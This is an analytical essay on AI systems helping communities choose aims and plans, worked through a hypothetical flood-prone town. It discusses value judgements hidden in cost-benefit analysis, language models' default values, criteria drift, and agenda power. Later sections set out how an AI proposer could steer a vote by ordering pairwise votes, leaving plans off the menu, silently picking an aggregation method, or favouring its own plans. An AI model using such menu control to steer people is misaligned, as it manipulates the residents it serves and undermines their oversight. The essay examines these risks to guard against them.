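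Putnam also points out that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories. An AI system does the same when it prefers the simpler of two flood models that fit the records equally well. These values concern how to describe the world correctly, so a town has little reason to vote on them. But if the two models predict flooding on different streets, the residents of those streets should hear about both models.

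### Values inside a cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a plan's expected gains and losses, usually in money. An analyst has to make value judgements to calculate the total, even though it looks like a fact because it is a single number.

Analysts usually count a future benefit for less than a present one. At a yearly discount rate $r$, a benefit $B$ that arrives in $t$ years is worth $B/(1+r)^t$ today. Suppose a town can spend $3 million now on a wall that will prevent $10 million of damage in fifty years. At a rate of 1%, preventing the damage is worth about $6.1 million today, so the town should build the wall. At 5%, it is worth about $0.9 million, so the town shouldn't. The right rate depends partly on facts, such as what the town could earn by investing the money. It can also include a value judgement that harm matters less because the people who suffer it will live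 later.

Another value judgment concerns how much a life is worth. Suppose a flood-warning system would cost $6 million and prevent two deaths. It passes a cost-benefit test only if the analyst values preventing a death at more than $3 million. Analysts often find a figure by asking what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Poorer people would usually pay less, because they have less to spend. A survey of what people would pay can't settle whether saving a life on a poor street should count for less than saving one on a rich street, so the analyst has to decide.

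The analyst also has to decide whose losses count and how to combine them. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) considers a hypothetical city that can put several polluting power plants in one neighbourhood or spread them out. In a majority vote, people who live elsewhere can put all the plants in that neighbourhood. If votes are weighted by how badly the decision would affect each person, the neighbourhood's residents have more influence.

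That may still not be enough to protect them. Suppose a city must place five plants among five neighbourhoods of 100 people each, and each plant does one unit of harm to everyone living near it. Putting all five in one neighbourhood, instead of one in each, spares 400 people one unit of harm each and adds four units for each of the other 100, so the weighted vote is tied at 400 to 400. The plants get spread out only if living near five is more than five times as bad as living near one, or if the city gives extra weight to the people who are worst off.

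Hofweber and colleagues note that regulators already make such judgements, often out of public view. For example, the US Clean Air Act sets general goals, and officials then have to trade cleaner air against economic costs. The researchers propose having separate AI models represent the preferences of each affected group, with a published rule for combining them. A regulator who rejected the result might have to explain why in public. They don't want a single language model to make the recommendation, because nobody could tell whether its stated reasons had determined its answer. Publishing the rule would make the value judgement much easier to see and criticise, but someone still has to choose the rule.

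An AI system could also leave the judgements open by recalculating the analysis for many discount rates, values of life and ways of counting losses, and showing the town where the best plan changes. Five settings for each of three judgements give 125 results, which a computer can easily summarise on a page, but ten judgements give almost ten million. The council will probably discuss a few of the settings and leave the rest at the system's defaults.

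### The values that models supply by default

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) studied what happens when people specify no values. In April 2026 they asked four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4) to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, such as pensions, health and housing. They told each model to act as a public policy expert and gave it the size of the budget and a short description of the country's problems. They ran every combination of model and country six times, which produced 48 budgets.

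On average, the models gave pensions and older people about 15% of the money in Spain and 14% in Germany. The researchers put the real share in Europe at 40% to 45%. The models gave housing more than four times its usual share, and employment twice its usual share.

Part of this gap arises because the models also had to allocate money to education, justice, the environment and other areas for which the reference figures list no share. A fairer test is to look at how each budget divides money among only the five areas that the researchers compare directly. The table's pension and housing figures are for Spain.

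| Area | Models' average | Reference | Models, as a share of these five | Reference, as a share of these five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

On this measure, the models allocate about as much to health and families as real governments do. They still give pensions only about half the usual share, and the gaps for housing and employment grow.

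Those gaps needn't reflect values. Governments have promised pensions to people who paid into the system for decades, and a model that overlooks those promises has made a factual mistake. The instructions also mentioned Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, though they mentioned its ageing population too. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán plausibly suggest that the models favour subjects that dominate public debate, but they didn't test this. A real budget also doesn't show what citizens want, since governments can get their priorities wrong.

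The differences between the models are better evidence, because all four received the same instructions. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6% of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion in a $390 billion budget. Claude's six answers all fell between about 24% and 26%, so chance doesn't explain its high figure. Other answers were much less stable, such as DeepSeek's share for Spanish health, which ranged from 7% to 24%. The developer's location explained little of the variation between models, since the American model Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek produced the most similar budgets.

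In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined which values models favor by default in personal advice. They took 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and relationships, each with two options, and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. They sorted these values into four groups and asked three models to choose between the options. Of the four groups, all three models chose care and connection least often when values conflicted, and they consistently preferred exploration and growth to it. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

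The models had to pick one option without explaining or qualifying it, and most real choices involve more than one value. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the models' choices with those of people given the same dilemmas. Perhaps many of the people who wrote to the forums would have been better off leaving a bad friendship, but a similar preference would matter in the river town, where a model might treat a buyout as a fresh start and give too little weight to neighbours' wish to stay together.

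Telling a model what to value should help, but it may not remove the values the model already has. Giovannelli and Kent built a debating system in which users can choose the ethical outlook of the model that judges the debate, and this choice strongly affected the debate's direction. Users can also set the weight on ethics to zero, but the researchers warn that the models' training still influences the result and that no system built on language models can guarantee neutral reasoning.

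A town can look for these values by asking several models to rank its plans twice, first with no weights and then with the residents' weights. If the models disagree only the first time, they were probably using different values of their own. If they disagree both times, the residents should compare the models' forecasts. Like Špecián's check for mistakes, this one would miss any values that all the models share.

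## Can people settle their aims before they see the options?

Giving several models the residents' weights helps only if the residents know how much each aim matters to them. The town could ask them before anyone draws up a plan, or wait until they can see what each plan would do to their own street. The order matters because an AI system that receives the aims first will search for options that serve those aims, and may overlook anything the residents left out.

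### Values first

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the American decision analyst Ralph Keeney says most people usually find some options and only then ask how to judge them. He calls this backward, because options matter only as ways of getting what people value. The first options that come to mind also tend to be familiar, and a group that goes straight to comparing them may never ask what else it wants. For example, people who set air pollution standards usually concentrate on parts per million of each pollutant. Asking the people affected what they value would also bring up health, visibility and jobs.

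Keeney's alternative, value-focused thinking, starts with a list of everything people want. The list will mix aims with means, so he sorts it by asking why each item matters. Someone in the river town wants a higher bank to keep water out of the streets, and wants the streets dry so that nobody drowns. If they have no further reason for wanting to prevent drownings, that is an aim, which Keeney calls a fundamental objective.

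The questions could go on until every answer was "a good life", which would bring in schools and hospitals. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* gives a rule for when to stop, which is that the group should be able to consider everything it could do about a fundamental objective. A flood committee can do this for preventing drowning, but not for giving people a good life.

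The group then works in the other direction and generates options by asking how it could achieve each aim. The higher bank is useful at this stage, but it shouldn't get a weight of its own. JPT's *Asset Management* explains why with the example of an oil pipeline. Preventing accidents matters because it saves lives, protects the environment and keeps the pipeline running, so an operator who scores accidents alongside those results counts the same benefit twice.

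Counting the same aim twice can change which option wins. With weights of 0.4 on safety and 0.3 on each of the other aims, the wetland beat the wall by 0.74 to 0.69. Suppose the residents add "keep water out of the streets", give it the same weight as safety, and scale all the weights down so they still add up to 1. If the wall scores 0.9 on the new item and the wetland 0.6, the wall wins by 0.75 to 0.70, although the residents' aims haven't changed.

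Keeney lets people look at options early. He thinks going back and forth between values and options is useful, and one of his ways of finding values is to ask what is good or bad about the options people already have in mind. But he wants values to guide the decision, and Keeney (2021) still tells businesses to state all their values for a decision before the later steps.

### An aim that nobody listed

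Suppose the river town tries this. The residents care most about safety, so they give it a weight of 0.8 and each of the other two aims 0.1. The buyout comes first with 0.86, and the wall gets 0.83. Then the AI system shows them a map of the houses the buyout would clear, and they see that it would empty the oldest street in town. Even people who live on the hill are upset, though nobody had listed the street as something to preserve.

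It doesn't take much concern for the street to change the result. Suppose the wall scores 0.9 on preserving it and the buyout scores 0. If the new aim gets a weight of $w$ and the old weights shrink to make room, the wall wins when

$$0.83(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.86(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w > \frac{0.03}{0.93} \approx 0.03$$

The residents may have already cared about the street and forgotten to say so. In that case the town needs to ask better questions at the start, and it can leave the rest to the AI system once it has a full list of aims. But the residents may have come to care about the street only when they saw what would happen to it. Better questions at the start would not have helped then, so the town must be able to revisit its aims after seeing the options.

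One way to tell the difference is to show people a list of possible aims, with no options on it, and see which they recognise. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down their objectives for choosing a business school or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which they had already written down.

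| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already written down | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (repeat) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students in the internship study were looking for internships and had a week to think. They still missed about half of their objectives, and on a nine-point scale they rated the missed ones at 6.8 on average, against 7.4 for those they had written down. The researchers also included an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9, so the students weren't approving whatever they saw. In the repeat of the business school study, 35% of participants had not written down the objective they later ranked first.

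Keeney found something similar at Seagate Software, where he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and let them revise their lists. On average, each executive named 36% of the 39 objectives in the combined list. But the managers endorsed that list as a group, so individual executives may not have cared about all 39.

These results make forgetting a good explanation for the oldest street. The results may overstate how much people forget, because the master lists divided objectives finely. The internship list, for instance, had separate entries for leadership skills and communication skills. A list can also suggest an aim that someone didn't have before. Bond and colleagues didn't test whether people with fuller lists make better choices.

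Better questions do help. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they were shown category names to consider. Warning people that they had missed important objectives and challenging them to do better also helped. An AI system could do this with every resident at little cost and then pool their answers. A category such as "places we would miss" might well have prompted someone to mention the oldest street.

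### Judging ends by their means

The American philosopher John Dewey doubted that people could finish such a list in advance. He thought goals emerge during action as "ends-in-view", which people adjust as they see what happens. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrows a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey finds the villagers absurd because they value the end without considering what it takes to get it.

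Keeney could reply that the villagers also wanted to keep their houses and should have put that on the list. The same reply would work for almost any change of mind, which is why it is hard to prove that an aim is new. However, the list would then have to include thousands of things that people would mind losing but have no reason to think about until a plan threatens them. The residents would have had to list the oldest street, the view from the bridge and the quiet of the churchyard before knowing that any plan affected these places.

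The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a related argument about officials in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). An official setting inflation policy could list every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth giving up for another, and compare every possible policy. Lindblom thought this would take an enormous amount of calculation and inquiry into people's values. Officials instead start with a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one.

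When people compare actual plans, they choose values and policies together. Lindblom's example of an official who has to move tenants out of condemned buildings resembles the river town's buyout. The official wants to empty the buildings promptly, find the tenants decent homes, and avoid friction with their new neighbours. Ranking these aims wouldn't show how much delay a better home is worth, but the official can compare two plans and decide whether the better homes in one are worth the extra delay. People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on aims. Lindblom noted that American liberals supported wider old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare, while conservatives supported it because they hoped it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

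AI has weakened part of Lindblom's argument, since a computer can now do the huge calculations. Finding out what people value is still hard. Small comparisons are a good way to do it when the town is deciding whether to raise a bank by another half metre, because people know roughly what the last half metre was like. They help less with clearing a street, which the town can't do a little at a time. Lindblom's account also creates a problem for Christiano's division of labour. If whoever compares the policies is also choosing the values, an AI system that does all the comparing will choose many of the values too.

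In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson describes how people can revise their aims without abandoning them. He argues that people often start with aims too vague to act on and then specify them by adding details such as how, where and for whom. The more specific aim has to remain a version of the original.

Residents who want to save the oldest street could mean its buildings or its community. If they mean the community, the town could move the households together to higher ground. If they mean the buildings, it could buy the houses and turn them into workshops that can survive a flood. Seeing the buyout plan helps the residents work out which they mean, and either answer suggests a new option. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Richardson applies the idea to government. Legislatures give agencies vague aims, so the officials who specify them are partly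 deciding what the aims are. He wants the public to take part in that reasoning. The same applies to an AI system that turns "save the street" into a number.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Dewey, Lindblom and Richardson all assume that people can learn what they want by looking at real options. Experiments suggest that people sometimes have no settled preference to learn about. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed students pairs of bets like this one:

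| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the pattern came from flaws in the experiments, but found it again.

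The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the sum they could win, because a price is also a sum of money, and then adjust too little for the odds. They pay more attention to the odds when they choose between the bets, so no single weighting of the odds against the winnings fits both answers. Similarly, residents in a flood survey may give more weight to results in dollars if they are asked what they would pay for each plan than if they are asked to choose between the plans. Asking about values before showing the options doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide how to ask.

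Choosing can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that after people choose, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. A resident whose cellar floods every spring probably has a firm view about flooding that no survey will shift much, but a resident on the hill may not. If the town votes for the buyout and only then reviews its aims, some of the hill residents may decide that they never cared much about the street. The town should therefore review its aims after seeing the plans but before voting on them.

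### Criteria drift

People who grade the output of AI systems run into the same problem on a small scale. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues gave nine programmers a tool for checking how well a language model picked out the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets. The programmers needed criteria to grade the model's answers, but they had to grade some answers to find out what their criteria were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said.

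The researchers called the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine programmers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them first required every name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require only that most were.

People who add a criterion because they have discovered a new fault seem to be learning. If they relax one because the model keeps failing to meet it, that may be sensible, but they may also be lowering their standards to fit what the model can do. In the river town, residents who had seen only plans that cleared some houses might stop asking for one that cleared none.

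Later studies find several kinds of change. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), someone using an AI scoring tool added the patient's age to a criterion about blood loss, after noticing that losing blood is more dangerous for children. They had remembered a fact about how to serve their aim, but the aim itself hadn't changed. In *iRULER* (2026), people found logical flaws in their own marking schemes when applying them to real pieces of writing.

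Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, collected criteria from dietitians, maths education experts and ordinary users before and after they saw a model's answers. Some of the new criteria corrected mistakes, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after the model recommended it. Others copied features of the answers, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular answers. They recommend that experts write their criteria first and then review the answers slowly, looking for what is missing. They haven't tested that procedure, and their study was small.

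The most encouraging evidence for stating weights early comes from *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025). The study asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and secretly included one idea in both. Ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. An AI system tuned to the first round of ratings seemed to find better ideas for the second, but this apparent improvement disappeared when Zhang and colleagues corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

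This suggests that a town can rely on its weights longer than on anyone's score for a particular plan. However, the study estimated the weights for the researchers as a group, so individual changes could have cancelled out. Both rounds also involved the same kind of idea, scored on the same eight qualities, and no surprise like the oldest street came up.

Machines can revise criteria too. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that automatically adds criteria as it compares a model's answers. Some of the new criteria rewarded evidence and practicality. This may be a good way to train a model, but a town that used it would be letting the machine add to the town's aims.

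### A map of pathways

In a 1963 essay, Jürgen Habermas described three ways of dividing work between experts and politicians. According to *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) and a longer draft of that article, the three differ in who decides on objectives and means.

| Model | Who works out the objectives | Who works out the means |
|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | Researchers | Researchers |
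| Decisionist | Policymakers | Researchers |
| Pragmatic | Researchers, policymakers and the public, in discussion | The same people, in the same discussion |

The rule that people set the aims and AI proposes the means is the decisionist model with AI in the place of researchers. Edenhofer and Kowarsch object that this model relies on researchers to recommend means without making value judgements, which they think is impossible, and that it gives researchers no role in examining the objectives.

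There is little evidence about which model works best. *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) compared alcohol prevention policies in the Swiss cantons. The best results came from cantons where administrators dominated and had strong ties to scientists. Sager measured the design of the policies and the services the cantons provided, so the study can't show whether the policies pursued what citizens wanted.

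Edenhofer and Kowarsch draw on Dewey to develop the pragmatic model. They want advisers to act as mapmakers, who work out several pathways, each combining objectives with means, and show the consequences of each. Their main example is the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. Suppose carbon taxes and subsidies achieve this partly through a large increase in bioenergy. Growing the crops could release more greenhouse gases as land use changes, and it could raise food prices. Food security then has to become an objective, and the other objectives may need new weights. If even the best means have severe side effects, the 2°C goal itself may have to change.

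This approach works whether people forgot an aim or have only just formed it, because seeing the side effects brings it to mind. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say it already guides part of the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2014, the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions compared the consequences of several temperature goals instead of recommending one. Edenhofer co-chaired that group, so he knows its work well but is not an independent judge of it. The example shows that advisers can draw such a map, but not that governments changed their aims because of it.

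Maps like this take a lot of work to make. Large environmental assessments take hundreds of researchers several years. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also expect some governments to resist having their policies examined afterwards. AI should make the drafting much less work, so even a small town could have a rough map of a dozen plans in a day.

### Revising aims and options in turns

The river town could combine Keeney's order with Edenhofer and Kowarsch's map:

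1. Residents list their aims and give them rough weights before they see any plans. The AI system prompts them with categories and pools their answers.
2. The system returns several very different plans, with their side effects on things that nobody listed as well as on the stated aims.
3. Residents add, specify or reweight aims, and record what changed and why.
4. The system looks for new plans and ranks all of them again, including those it ranked low before.
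5. The town repeats steps 2 to 4 until a round makes no difference to the leading plan, or time runs out. Then it votes.

People no longer finish choosing their aims before the AI system starts work, so the division between setting aims and proposing means remains only as a rule about who can change the aims. The system can show residents something that makes them want to change an aim, but only the residents can change it. Until they do, the system keeps working towards the existing aims, as in the community investment design from *Understanding-First AI Engineering*.

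Letting people revise their aims also gives them a chance to cheat. A company that builds walls could wait until the wetland plan was ahead and then claim that preventing mosquito bites was an important aim. The written list from step 1 helps to prevent this, because everyone can see which aims were added late and which plan they favour. The town could also apply any new aim to its later decisions, so the company would have to meet the mosquito aim if it wanted to dig a drainage pond.

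In the strong version of the division, people state their aims and AI settles the rest, so residents never see the plans. They would not find out that they were losing the oldest street until demolition began. The system could ask them whenever a plan would badly damage something that wasn't on the list, but it would already need a good idea of what they would mind losing. A buyout has thousands of side effects, including more shade on a car park and a longer walk to the post office, and the system would have to work out that it should ask about the street and not the car park.

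## How much power does the author of the menu have?

In each round, the river town's residents can react only to the plans the AI system shows them. Even if they vote freely and everything the system writes is true, its choice of plans can decide the result. Political scientists have studied this kind of agenda power for decades, mostly in committees and legislatures, where a chair decides what members vote on.

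### The order of the votes

Suppose the town has three blocs of voters of equal size:

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall bloc | Wall | Buyout | Wetland |
| Buyout bloc | Buyout | Wetland | Wall |
| Wetland bloc | Wetland | Wall | Buyout |

Two of the three blocs prefer the wall to the buyout, two prefer the buyout to the wetland, and two prefer the wetland to the wall. Whatever the town picks, two thirds of its voters would prefer the same alternative. Political scientists call this a majority cycle. The Habermas Machine's voting rule can break a cycle if some majorities are larger than others, but here they are all the same size.

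Many councils vote on two options at a time and put the winner up against the next one. If everyone votes for the option they prefer in each vote, the option that enters last wins:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyout beats wetland | Wall beats buyout | Wall |
| Wetland beats wall | Buyout beats wetland | Buyout |
| Wall beats buyout | Wetland beats wall | Wetland |

Voters who anticipate this can counter it by voting strategically. In the top row, the buyout bloc ends up with the wall, which it likes least. If it voted for the wetland in the first vote, the wetland would go on to beat the wall. But a chair who expects voters to look ahead can still get the wall by pairing it with the wetland first and leaving the buyout for last. A vote for the wetland then has the same effect as a vote for the buyout, because the buyout would beat the wetland in the second vote.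 The wall and wetland blocs both prefer the wall to the buyout, so they vote for the wall and it wins. The chair can get any of the three results either way, but needs to know how far ahead voters are looking.

The American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chair's power can be much greater when options differ in more than one respect, such as the height of a wall and the number of houses the town buys. Suppose each voter has an ideal combination and prefers options closer to it. Then, unless there is an option that no other can beat, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. For any $x$ and $y$, there is a chain

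$$x = z_0,\ z_1,\ \ldots,\ z_k = y$$

in which a majority prefers each option to the one before it. An unbeatable option usually requires an unlikely balance of opinion. McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences in 1979.

The same thing can happen when people share out money. Suppose three neighbourhoods of equal size are about to divide a flood budget of 100 into shares of 34, 33 and 33. The chair comes from the first neighbourhood and proposes 50, 50 and 0 instead. The first two neighbourhoods gain, so the proposal passes. The chair then proposes 98, 0 and 2. The first and third neighbourhoods gain, so this passes too, and the chair's neighbourhood ends up with almost the whole budget after two majority votes.

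The theorem shows that such a chain exists, but a chair may not always be able to use it. The second neighbourhood might guess that accepting 50 would soon leave it with nothing. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that a chair can reach far fewer results when voters look ahead. The chair also has to know what everyone wants, and needs the right to keep calling votes and to choose when to stop.

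The theorem also doesn't apply when options differ in only one respect. If residents disagree only about the height of the wall, and each prefers heights closer to their own ideal, the median voter's ideal beats every other height, because at least half of the voters want the wall that high or higher and at least half want it that high or lower. The order of the votes then makes no difference, as long as that height is on the menu.

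An AI system could overcome some of the practical limits. If it has collected every resident's aims and weights, it knows what they want much better than a mayor does, and it can search for a useful chain of votes in seconds. It would still need control over the voting procedure, which it doesn't have if the town votes on the whole menu at once.

### Take it or leave it

Sometimes people vote on a single proposal, and a fallback takes effect if they reject it. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this in 1978. Suppose the town is deciding how much to spend on flood defences, and each voter prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. The median voter wants to spend 50, and if the town votes no, spending will be 20.

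The fallback is 30 below the median voter's ideal, so she dislikes it exactly as much as spending 80. She will therefore vote for 79 if the only alternative is 20. So will everybody who wants to spend more than she does, which gives the proposal a majority. If the fallback is 40, a proposer who wants high spending can get only almost 60. In general, if the median voter's ideal is $m$ and the fallback $q$ is below it, the proposer can pass any amount $x$ such that

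$$q < x < 2m - q$$

The proposer has more power when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal later studied school budget votes in Oregon, where rejecting a budget could leave a district without enough money to keep its schools open.

In the river town, the fallback might be another winter without flood defences. A system that presents a single plan in October would then have more power than one that presents the same plan in April. But residents who reject an AI-written plan can usually get another within minutes. Unless a deadline or rule prevents this, their fallback is the next plan, and the proposer has much less power than in the model.

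Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested what happens when a language model controls the only offer. Copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups, and each had instructions to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative publicly asked for a plan. Another chose the single offer, and then all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

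| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Remaining group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting group's representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. In all 60 games like this, that representative asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but such a plan passed in only 6 games. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, one passed in 31. The failures came from the proposals, because the voters approved every offer that helped everyone, and the representative whose group stood to lose rejected every offer that would have harmed it.

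The proposer had considerable power but wasted it. It could have offered the other compromise, which would have passed and given its own group 57 instead of 41. Even choosing plans at random would have brought a plan that benefited everyone to a vote about half the time. A stronger model might avoid this mistake, but it would also be better at getting the most for its own group. With a veto, the requesting group could protect itself from a loss but couldn't get its preferred plan onto the ballot.

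In Ali's earlier games with GPT-4.1, majority voting didn't even protect groups from losses. When interests conflicted, majorities passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 made one group worse off. A town wouldn't normally tell its adviser to favour one neighbourhood, but a company that wanted to build the wall might tell a system it supplied to do so.

### Leaving an option out

With the three equal blocs, a proposer can determine the winner without controlling the order of the votes, by leaving one option off the menu. If the proposer leaves out the wetland, the wall beats the buyout by two blocs to one. Leaving out the wall makes the buyout win, and leaving out the buyout makes the wetland win.

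When a system ranks plans by weighted scores, leaving out the last-place plan can change which plan comes first. Suppose the system rescales the river town's scores so that, for each aim, the best plan on the menu gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The residents weight safety at 0.45, low cost at 0.25 and keeping homes at 0.30.

| Option | Safety | Low cost | Homes kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.80 | 0 | 0.875 | **0.62** |
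| Wetland | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Buyout | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.53 |

The wall wins. Now the system drops the buyout, perhaps to keep its report short, and rescales the remaining scores:

| Option | Safety | Low cost | Homes kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0.55** |
| Wall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

Without the buyout, the wetland wins, although neither remaining plan has changed. Rescaling has again made a weight count for too much, because the small gap between the wall and the wetland on keeping homes (0.8 against 0.9 on the original scale) now gets the full weight of 0.30.

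The town can prevent this reversal by fixing its scales in advance. On the original scales, the wall and the wetland each score 0.72 under these weights, whether or not the buyout is on the menu. The town could also ask residents to set their weights again whenever the menu changes. Neither precaution helps if the system leaves out the plan that would have won.

Omissions are also hard to notice. Residents can check the system's cost estimate for a wall, but they may never think to ask about a plan they haven't seen. This matters even if the system intends nothing by the omission. The Habermas Machine, for instance, shows people only four of its 64 drafts because nobody wants to read them all.

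### Who decides how to combine preferences?

If a town asks an AI system for one ranking of all the plans, nobody has to choose an order for the votes. But the system still needs a way to combine residents' differing preferences, and reasonable methods can produce different rankings.

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models choices like this one, in which two people have rated five options from 0 to 10:

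| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, 10, but one of the two people would hate it. Option D totals only 8, but both people rate it 4, which is the highest minimum rating of any option. When the users let the models choose a reasonable method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, while Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

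Du tested 1,200 cases in which the two methods disagreed, half with made-up ratings and half with real ratings of films. When the users said nothing about who should choose the method, each model made a single recommendation at least 93% of the time. When the users said they wanted to make that choice themselves, only one of the 3,600 responses contained a recommendation. In nearly all the others, the model explained which option each method favoured and asked the users which method they wanted.

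The models could apply either method perfectly when Du told them which one to use, but they often disagreed when left to decide. With the made-up ratings and no instruction about who should choose, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total 95.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 43.9% of the time. With the film ratings, GPT's figure fell to 55.6%. When asked the same question twice, Claude changed its choice in about 20% of cases.

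This is a large power for a system to exercise without mentioning it. In the river town, judging plans by their total rating could favour clearing forty families' homes if thousands of other residents gained a little. Judging plans by their lowest rating would probably protect those families. Residents can take back this decision by specifying a method in a single sentence, but only if they know there is a decision to make. Du's cases involved two people and numerical ratings, so they don't show how models would combine a thousand written opinions.

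### Do AI systems narrow the menu?

A system could also keep offering the same few plans because it predicts they are most likely to please. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of narrowing when people let AI choose for them. In one experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from a list of 150 films, books or podcasts. The researchers then had language models choose from the same lists. A generic model was given no information about the person, while a personalised one was given a summary of that person's conversations with ChatGPT.

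| Compared with people's own choices | Generic model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | Much less unusual | More unusual |
| Variety of topics | More varied | About the same |
| Variety of the kinds of people the items appeal to | More varied | Less varied |

The generic model chose popular items but spread them widely, and the personalised model did nearly the opposite. In an earlier study of 1,000 Facebook users, both kinds of model favoured popular pages, but the effects were small. Nobody in these studies was choosing a policy, so it is hard to say what the results imply for decisions such as flood plans. A generic model might recommend a flood wall to every town because walls are common, and a model that had read a town's old minutes might recommend what the council had done before.

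The researchers also showed people all 150 items in either a random order or one chosen by a generic or personalised model. More reassuringly, the order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's choices were. This suggests that a model has less power when it sorts a complete menu than when it shortens the menu. However, the researchers did not measure how often people took whatever came first.

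Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that the more serious narrowing happens before anyone sees a list of options, because AI systems influence which futures seem realistic or responsible. People can therefore have many options without making a meaningful choice. For example, if a system defines a family's need as a predicted cost, every option it produces will be a way of managing that cost. Ji's argument is philosophical, and the paper does not measure the effect. Human planners define problems too, but different towns usually have different planners, while hundreds of towns could use the same model.

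### Do models prefer their own plans?

Residents can add plans to the menu, but an AI system may then have to rank those plans against its own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A resident's plan may therefore still be better than the system's, but it could lose if the system favours its own work.

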